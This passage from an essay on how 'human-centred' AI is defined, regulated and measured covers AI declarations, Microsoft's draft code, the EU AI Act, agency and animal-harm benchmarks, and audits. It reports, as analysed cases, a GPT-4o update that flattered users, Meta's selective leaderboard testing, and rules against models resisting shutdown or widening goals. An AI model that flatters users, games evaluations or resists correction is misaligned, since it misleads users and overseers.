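*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is the clearest statement of the control view. It groups 33 principles under five headings, the first of which is "Keeping Humans in Charge". Several principles concern welfare, such as testing chatbots for harm to mental health before release, and several concern rights, such as freedom of speech and control over personal data. But human control is the only thing the signatories call "non-negotiable".

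This is a change of emphasis for the institute. The first of its Asilomar principles in 2017 was about beneficial intelligence, and the 16th was that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The first principle of the 2026 text includes nearly the same sentence as that 16th principle. This wording allows delegation, so a parliament that handed disability claims to an AI system could still conform. The next principle is stricter, because it requires that people have the "authority and capacity" to override AI. If the benefits office dismissed its officials and nobody else knew how to judge a claim, parliament would keep the authority but lose the capacity. An auditor could test this by suspending the AI for a week and counting how many claims the staff could decide.

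The Declaration's supporters have little else in common. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former US National Security Advisor Susan Rice, trade unions and evangelical Christian groups among them. They endorse only "the spirit" of the principles, and they may have found it easier to agree on who should be in charge than on what a good life is. Hardin also cites a poll in which 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The poll statement mentions no trade-off, so the result doesn't show how many would accept 400 extra mistakes a year to keep that control.

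Other recent texts rank the three meanings differently. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) defines humanity's interests as including international law and respect for human rights, so AI that made people richer by violating their rights would not serve those interests. Its signatories also demand human control over nuclear weapons, with no automated system ever making the final decision to launch. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a public draft from a group at Oxford, puts dignity first, opening with a commitment to the worth of "every natural human person". The word "natural" presumably excludes companies, which are legal persons, as well as AI systems.

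### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a plan for very advanced AI that works "in service of" people, helps with the world's biggest problems and keeps humanity in control. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. When helping people and keeping them in control conflict, the draft puts control first. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

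That ranking can allow preventable harm. Suppose a hospital's AI agent detects a dangerous dose but has no permission to change prescriptions. Under the draft, it should alert the staff and leave the prescription alone, even if nobody reads the alert in time. Microsoft could reply that hospital agents that break rules whenever they are confident would be more dangerous overall. That is plausible, but it is another insurance argument, and its strength depends on how often the agents would be wrong.

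Gibson (2026) summarises the other main rules in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. Models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, hide what they are doing, or widen the goals they were given. They may not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and any AI system they delegate work to must accept shutdown too. Several of these rules are easier to test than a promise to benefit humanity. For example, a tester can order a model to stop halfway through a task and count how often it complies.

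But the draft mostly gives control to Microsoft and those it authorises. The code overrides users' preferences, and neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can lift its prohibitions. Such fixed prohibitions are sensible for cyberattacks, but under this arrangement a model could obey every shutdown order while a business used it against the interests of the people it affects. The Pro-Human signatories' principles against concentrating power partly address this problem. Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

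### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly that November about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

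Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination. Disability claims are harder to classify. The AI applies a law that parliament passed, which sounds like a task, but it also decides what "unable to work" means where the law is unclear, and deciding that for thousands of people is part of governing them. A government could also hand over one task after another until few decisions were left to people, without deciding to be governed by AI. To notice this, someone would have to track the share of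 public decisions that AI makes and how many of them officials could still take back.

### Measuring support for human agency

Control over AI as a whole is different from an individual user's control over their own life. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 20 AI models support the second kind of control. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future" by taking action, and it tests six behaviours that the researchers think support this capacity. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and filtered them for quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the 20 models' replies.

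Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for every fault, down to a minimum of zero, so 100% in the table means no deductions. In the test on learning, a student asks for guidance with a problem but not for the answer. A model loses seven points for giving the answer anyway, five for giving a method that takes no thought to follow, and four for asking no guiding questions.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average of 20 models | Best reported model or developer |
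|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 66.9% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, above money | 41.6% | Meta's models, 56.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 30.7% | Anthropic's models, 34.8% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% | Anthropic's models, 60.7% |
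| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% | Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 48.3% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a partner or financial adviser | 37.2% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 93.5% |

The average over all six is about 32%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on value manipulation, with 23.3%, because they tended to steer users back towards conventional choices. On important decisions, a typical model hesitated and then recommended what to do. These models are old now, so the scores illustrate the method better than they describe current products. The good results were also fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked fewer useful questions when the researchers added almost anything to the request, such as a limit on the answer's length.

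The test depends on contestable judgements about what agency is. A model gets full marks for going along with a user who prefers palindromic numbers to money, but loses marks for going along with a user who wants the model to decide whether they should quit their job. One defence is that the second user risks losing the habit of deciding, while the first keeps it. But the Pro-Human signatories say that people should choose whether to delegate decisions, and the second user has chosen to delegate this one. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably see a refusal as restricting the user's agency.

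Ordinary people disagree about it too. The researchers asked 468 people to mark 900 of the replies, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The AI marker's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58, but only 0.29 on encouraging learning. ImpactBench's experts also agreed least about a learning-related behaviour, which suggests the concept needs work before anyone sets a threshold for it.

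*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be undermining people's own judgement. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some, the AI gave users definitive moral verdicts on people they knew. In others, users seemed to send personal messages exactly as the AI had written them. Conversations with the potential for such harm became more common over time, and users rated these conversations more highly. A developer that trained its models mainly on users' approval could therefore reduce users' agency without noticing.

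Other researchers are building tests for particular settings. The Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* introduces the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, which tests whether a chatbot that offers mental health support starts doing users' thinking for them. Such a chatbot can give good advice and still leave the user less able to cope next time.

### Animals and ecosystems

All three meanings of "human-centred" leave out nonhumans, except where they matter to people. In *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), Andrea Owe and Seth Baum looked for attention to nonhumans in AI research, ethics principles and projects, and found it limited and inconsistent, with most of it in research on the moral status of AI itself. They argue that people should value at least some nonhumans for their own sake, because the traits that give humans moral importance, such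 as the capacity to suffer, aren't unique to humans. Developers would then have to consider nonhumans when choosing projects and accounting for side effects such as energy use. Owe and Baum deliberately leave open which nonhumans count and how to weigh their interests against those of people, so they make a case for new criteria but don't supply any.

Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse make a more specific case in *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022). Singer has long argued that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the species. He and Tse point out that AI already affects animals, for example when farms monitor them with cameras or a self-driving car has to react to one on the road. Language models can also repeat the prejudices about animals in their training data.

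A human-centred test would miss effects on animals. Suppose a camera system on a chicken farm spots disease early, so that the farmer can keep 20% more birds in the same shed without more of them dying. Chicken gets cheaper, nobody's rights are infringed and the farmer can switch the cameras off at any time. The system therefore passes a test of human welfare, rights and control. The birds have less room, though they may be healthier, and the test doesn't require anyone to ask whether they are better or worse off.

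Researchers have begun to test language models for such blind spots. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues built AnimalHarmBench (2025) from 1,850 questions posted on Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones, which combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios. AI judges assess whether each answer would tend to increase or decrease harm to animals. The scores differed significantly between leading models and between kinds of animal.

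In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues tested models on 1,003 statements that discriminate by species. The models reliably recognised the discrimination but rarely condemned it. They often justified harming farm animals while refusing to justify harming other animals. When they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. A critic of Singer might be content with all of these results, so the scores can't count as failures until someone defends a view about what we owe animals.

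### AI systems themselves

Whether AI systems could matter for their own sake is even more disputed. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count in themselves. It considers the question open enough to justify some caution. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejects this in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He says that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer, and that if a company trains an AI to believe it may have rights, people may find that AI impossible to control.

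These are separate claims, and the danger he describes is not evidence that AI systems lack feelings. If they could suffer, the danger would be a reason not to build them. The Pro-Human signatories take roughly this position. They oppose legal personhood for AI and say nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", which assumes such a design is possible. People who disagree about whether current AI is conscious could all support that rule. But there is no accepted indicator of consciousness in AI, so auditors could not yet check whether a developer had followed the rule.

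### Do human interests cover enough?

A common reply is that human interests already include a healthy environment. The philosopher Bryan Norton argued that people who value nature for its own sake and people who value it for humanity's sake will support much the same policies, provided the second group takes a broad, long-term view. This argument works fairly well for rivers, forests and the climate, and a company would need the same figures on its emissions and water use either way. It works less well for a rare beetle whose loss would not matter to anyone, and hardly at all for farm animals, because people can keep benefiting from cheap meat while the animals do badly.

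People have agreed on wider criteria in general terms, which counts against another reply, that such criteria are harder to agree on and enforce. The EU's expert group wanted developers to consider "other sentient beings" as stakeholders, and the Montréal Declaration of 2018 calls for AI to increase the well-being of all sentient beings. Disagreements begin with thresholds, as they do for inclusiveness, but thresholds can be settled too. EU law requires at least 750 square centimetres per caged hen, which is a definite version of van de Poel's rule about floor area.

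Enforcement is a more serious problem. Civil society groups could take the Dutch government to court over SyRI because the people it affected had rights the groups could invoke. Hens can't bring a complaint, so inspectors or animal welfare groups would have to act for them and would need access to the farm's data. A company with poor results for people might also use good results for animals to raise its overall score. A regulator could avoid this by leaving the meaning of "human-centred" unchanged and adding a separate requirement for systems that clearly affect animals. For the camera system, the requirement could be that the share of birds with difficulty walking must not rise when the farmer adds more birds.

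## Do these requirements bind anyone, and do they change what developers do?

A regulator can require outcomes such as healthy hens or equal service only where the law gives it the power, and most texts that call for inclusive, beneficial or sustainable AI are voluntary. The main exception is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which backs some of its requirements with large fines. Technical standards and companies' own missions also create some obligations, but mostly to customers and shareholders.

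### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act regulates AI by risk. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. One is social scoring, and the newest, banned since 2 December 2026, is AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products such as surgical robots. Others have sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets public benefits.

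No provision of the Act requires an AI system to benefit anyone. The Act mainly protects people from harm, and it treats inclusiveness, human benefit and sustainability very unequally.

| Subject | What the Act provides | Force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it (Article 27) | Duty | December 2027 |
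| Accessibility | High-risk systems must meet existing EU accessibility rules (Article 16) | Duty | December 2027, or August 2028 for products |
| Energy use of general-purpose models | Developers must document a model's known or estimated energy use (Article 53, Annex XI) | Duty, but no limit on energy | August 2025 |
| Energy standards | The Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to save energy (Article 40) | Duty on the Commission | August 2026 |
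| Environment and inclusive design | Developers and users of any AI system can adopt codes of conduct (Article 95) | Voluntary | August 2026 |
| Social benefit | Developers of some public-interest systems may reuse personal data in supervised tests (Article 59) | Permission | August 2026 |

The accessibility duty in Article 16 is the most definite of these, because it refers to rules that already exist. Article 27 is much looser, because it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Under the original wording, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces, a benefits office that wanted software to decide disability claims would have to describe how and how often it would use the software, who might be harmed and how, and how people would oversee it. It would also have to plan for complaints and send the results to a national authority. But the office could report a serious risk to disabled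 claimants and still go ahead, unless the authority or another law stopped it. The job centre's chatbot, which only gives advice, probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The Act asks for measurable sustainability goals only from organisations that volunteer to follow a code of conduct. Under Article 95, these codes are supposed to have "clear objectives and key performance indicators", including for environmental sustainability.

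The Commission's energy duties are slight, and the SDI Alliance, which works on the sustainability of digital infrastructure, calls companies' own duties "equally meager." Developers of general-purpose models give their energy figures to regulators on request but don't have to publish them, so the duty does little to help customers compare chatbots. The Commission has to request standards for developing these models energy-efficiently. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

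Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a copy of the amended text. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaching Article 27, so each country decides what happens to a public body that skips its assessment. People can complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system listed in the annex.

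### The delay

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and 2 August 2028 for products. One reason was that the standards bodies had missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

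Systems that are already in use get even more time. If a company starts selling credit-scoring software in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to the software only if the company significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the benefits office could use its software for more than two and a half years before the duties took effect.

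The amendments also changed some of the requirements. Organisations originally had to aim for a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to support its development, and need not "guarantee any specific level". "Sufficient" was already vague, and auditors now have even less to check. A more helpful change allows many more organisations, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. That makes disaggregated results easier to produce, though the text states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

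In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time. This is largely right for developers, since most of the duties for high-risk AI will still take effect. But a 16-month delay is a real change for someone denied a benefit by faulty software in 2027, and the ban on sexual images made without consent is new.

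### Three checks out of 66

How little the Act contains on human benefit and sustainability becomes clear when someone tries to audit it. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translated the Act into checks, which they grouped under 11 headings. Seven of the headings come from the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group. Of the 66 checks, nine concern privacy and data governance and another nine concern risk management. Only three come under "societal and environmental well-being":

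- whether the system tracks its energy use and carbon footprint
- whether its design respects fundamental rights
- whether the organisation has an independent ethics committee or officer

A developer could pass all three checks with a system that wasted electricity and helped nobody. The energy check, like the energy indicators in SCAIS, sets no limit.

Even these three checks go beyond the Act. Buscemi and colleagues attribute them to Articles 27 and 40, which they interpret as requiring systems to align with "broader ethical and sustainability goals". But Article 27, as AGORA reproduces it, mentions neither energy nor ethics committees, and its duties fall on organisations that use AI, not on those that develop it. Article 40 concerns technical standards, and its energy clause sets out what the Commission is to request. The checks rest mainly on UNESCO's Recommendation and an auditors'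 manual, neither of which is binding. Buscemi and colleagues say that their headings add no obligations to the Act, but this one does, because a company could fail the energy check without breaching either article.

They make the opposite mistake on accessibility. They include a useful check that a system works with assistive technologies, but trace it to Article 10, on data, and Article 27, on rights assessments. They overlook the explicit accessibility duty in Article 16.

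### Certificates and missions

Outside the EU, the best-known requirements for managing AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks, and assess the impact its systems could have on individuals, groups and societies. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies the choice. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, explains how to carry out the impact assessment and record both benefits and harms.

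An outside body can certify a company under 42001 and withdraw the certificate if the company stops conforming. A customer can also write the standard into a contract and sue over a breach. 42005 is guidance, so there are no requirements for a company to fail. Neither standard gives rights to people harmed by the AI. A 42001 certificate, like conformity with IEEE 7000, concerns procedures, so a company could get one even if blind people couldn't use its chatbot. The certificate also doesn't count as proof of compliance with the AI Act. The European Parliament's researchers explain that only the EU's harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity.

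Companies promise far more in their mission statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee does, and the person owed that duty can normally enforce it in court. Humanity as a whole can't sue, and the charter is probably not a contract with anyone.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's stated benefit is that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) should benefit all of humanity. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting this balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them.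 OpenAI was valued at $500 billion that month, so 2% was worth $10 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Courts also defer heavily to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have more power over OpenAI than the public does, because they supervise the non-profit foundation that controls it. Before they let the restructuring go ahead, they secured commitments that the foundation would appoint the company's board and that directors would consider only the mission on safety and security questions. They could sue OpenAI if it broke these commitments. But the safety commitment would do little to help an official show that the benefits weren't reaching everyone, because OpenAI has set no indicator for that part of its mission.

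A company can also give up this legal form. Elon Musk's xAI was founded as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, as CNBC reported in 2025.

### Can principles work without a profession?

A comparison with medicine suggests why weak enforcement matters. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but argued that they are unlikely to work as well in AI, which lacks four things that medicine has.

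The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a duty to put the patient first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders. The second is a professional history. Medicine's codes have developed over centuries, often after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields, need no licence, and may never meet the people their systems harm. The third is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as review committees that decide hard cases and build precedents. The fourth is accountability through law and professional bodies that can punish misconduct.

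Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles hides deep disagreements, which appear only when someone has to act on words like "fairness". He also points out that companies' commitments give governments a reason to put off regulation.

One objection is that drug companies also answer to shareholders and have no patients of their own, yet they test their products thoroughly. Mittelstadt correctly replies that strict regulation forces them to, but this suggests that his fourth point matters much more than the first two. AI may not need a profession with a Hippocratic oath if regulators can demand good evidence before a product goes on sale and punish companies that mislead them.

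In 2019, when no unified legal framework for AI gave companies clear duties towards users, he also wrote that the approach based on principles could count as successful if such a framework emerged from AI ethics. The AI Act partly meets this condition, because the expert group's principles strongly influenced it and it provides for fines. But it doesn't require developers to put users' interests first, and most of its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

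Jessica Morley and colleagues looked at the third gap, the missing methods, in *Ethics as a Service* (2021). They found existing tools either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool, such as a checklist, lets a company interpret each question to suit itself. A strict tool, such as software that applies one definition of fairness everywhere, doesn't adjust to context. For example, requiring the same rate of positive predictions for every group may suit job advertisements but would be dangerous in cancer screening, where the groups' real rates of illness may differ. They propose splitting the work between an independent board and the company's own staff, much as Taddeo and colleagues later did for military AI.

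Luke Munn is harsher in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). He calls the principles meaningless because they are too vague to guide anyone, isolated because they exist in an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. Björn Lundgren defended guidelines against Munn in *In Defense of Ethical Guidelines* (2023).

Munn is mostly right that principles do little on their own, but that doesn't make them useless. A vague principle can still help to start a law, as the expert group's principles did, and employees and journalists can hold a company to it. A lack of penalties also doesn't prove that a text has no effect, since many people follow rules that nobody enforces. We need evidence to tell whether developers do.

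### What studies of developers have found

In the most direct test, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make ethical decisions in 11 scenarios. Asking some of them to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computer scientists, made no noticeable difference to their decisions. The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code isn't enough to change their decisions. It can't rule out slower effects, such as a code that shapes training or gives someone the courage to object in a meeting.

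Interviews help explain why good intentions often have little effect. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed another 267. Many teams lacked the data or tools to look for unfairness, and some discovered serious problems only when customers complained. Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 organisations and found that work on fairness often depended on a few committed individuals. The practitioners thought a checklist could support these individuals if it fitted into the team's existing work. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations and found that most organisations reacted to outside pressure instead of planning ahead.

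Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies. The interviewees had trouble getting attention in firms that centred on product launches. The companies rewarded staff for improving numbers, and ethics was hard to express as a number. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work relied on. The findings give some support to the search for indicators, because a requirement without an indicator may be easy to ignore in such a company.

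The people who agreed to these interviews probably care more about ethics than their colleagues do, and most of the interviews took place before the boom in generative AI. They show which obstacles exist but can't measure how a requirement changes developers' work.

More recent studies measure conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it. The study also can't show whether the companies would have behaved differently without the promises.

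Developers may even have become less transparent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, gave leading developers an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the indicators and the list of companies between the two years, so changes in behaviour explain only part of the fall. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

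### A law with an indicator but little enforcement

New York City shows what can happen when a requirement is both binding and measurable. Since July 2023, employers who use certain software to choose among job applicants have needed an independent bias audit every year and have had to publish the results. The main indicator is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

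If the software selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. Older federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law has no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks it. In December 2025 the state's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

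Publicity sometimes changes what developers do more than a law does. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software that guessed people's gender from photographs. They reported results separately by skin colour and gender, and named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 18 to 30 percentage points. The error rates for the same group were 31% at Amazon and 23% at Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered.

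The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes it likely that the audit caused much of the improvement, although two companies are a small comparison group. But the three companies knew how the auditors would test them. They could have improved their software for everyone, or mainly for photographs like those in the test.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart described this danger in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later summed it up: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An indicator usually works because it correlates with what people care about. Once a good result brings money or praise, people look for ways to improve the indicator, and some of those ways don't improve what it was meant to measure.

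LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version the public could download was later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score can inflate a result even without any tuning. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. The job centre's supplier would also get an inflated result if it ran the 200-question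 test on 27 equally good chatbots and reported only the best score.

In the same month, OpenAI had a problem more directly related to human benefit when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage their anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other safeguards. People like agreement, so a model can get more approval by being less useful to them. The product got worse as the developers improved an indicator of what users wanted, though there is no sign that anyone was trying to cheat.

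### Making measures harder to game

Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky recommended remedies in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022), including outside audits, the use of many measures together, and accounts from the people affected.

Outside audits work only if the auditor has a reason to be honest. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that inspected them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported much more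 truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

The AI Act mostly relies on developers to assess their own products, which is a weaker check than the system that failed in Gujarat. This includes developers of software for benefits, hiring or exams. Among the sensitive uses in the Act's annex, outside assessors currently cover only biometric systems, such as face recognition, according to the European Union's amendments. National authorities can investigate later, but their staff will need to check more thoroughly than New York City's did.

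Using several indicators makes gaming harder, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. This works only if the indicators can give conflicting results. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and a trial with users, and both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results. At the job centre, three tests built from the same 200 questions would offer little protection. Combining one test with a sample of real conversations and a monthly meeting with advisers who hear the complaints would make gaming harder.

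The third remedy is to keep measuring what happens to people after release. The AI Act will require this for high-risk systems, although the amendments replaced a compulsory template for the monitoring plan with a voluntary one. For the job centre, the best outcome to track may be the share of users who receive the benefits they are entitled to. That share is slow to measure and depends on much besides the chatbot, so tracking it can't replace testing before release.

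Outcomes can become targets too. If the centre's funding depended on having few rejected claims, staff could improve the figure by discouraging people with complicated cases from applying. An evaluator could catch this by contacting a random sample of everyone who approached the centre, including people who never filed a claim. The centre shouldn't know in advance whom the evaluator will call.
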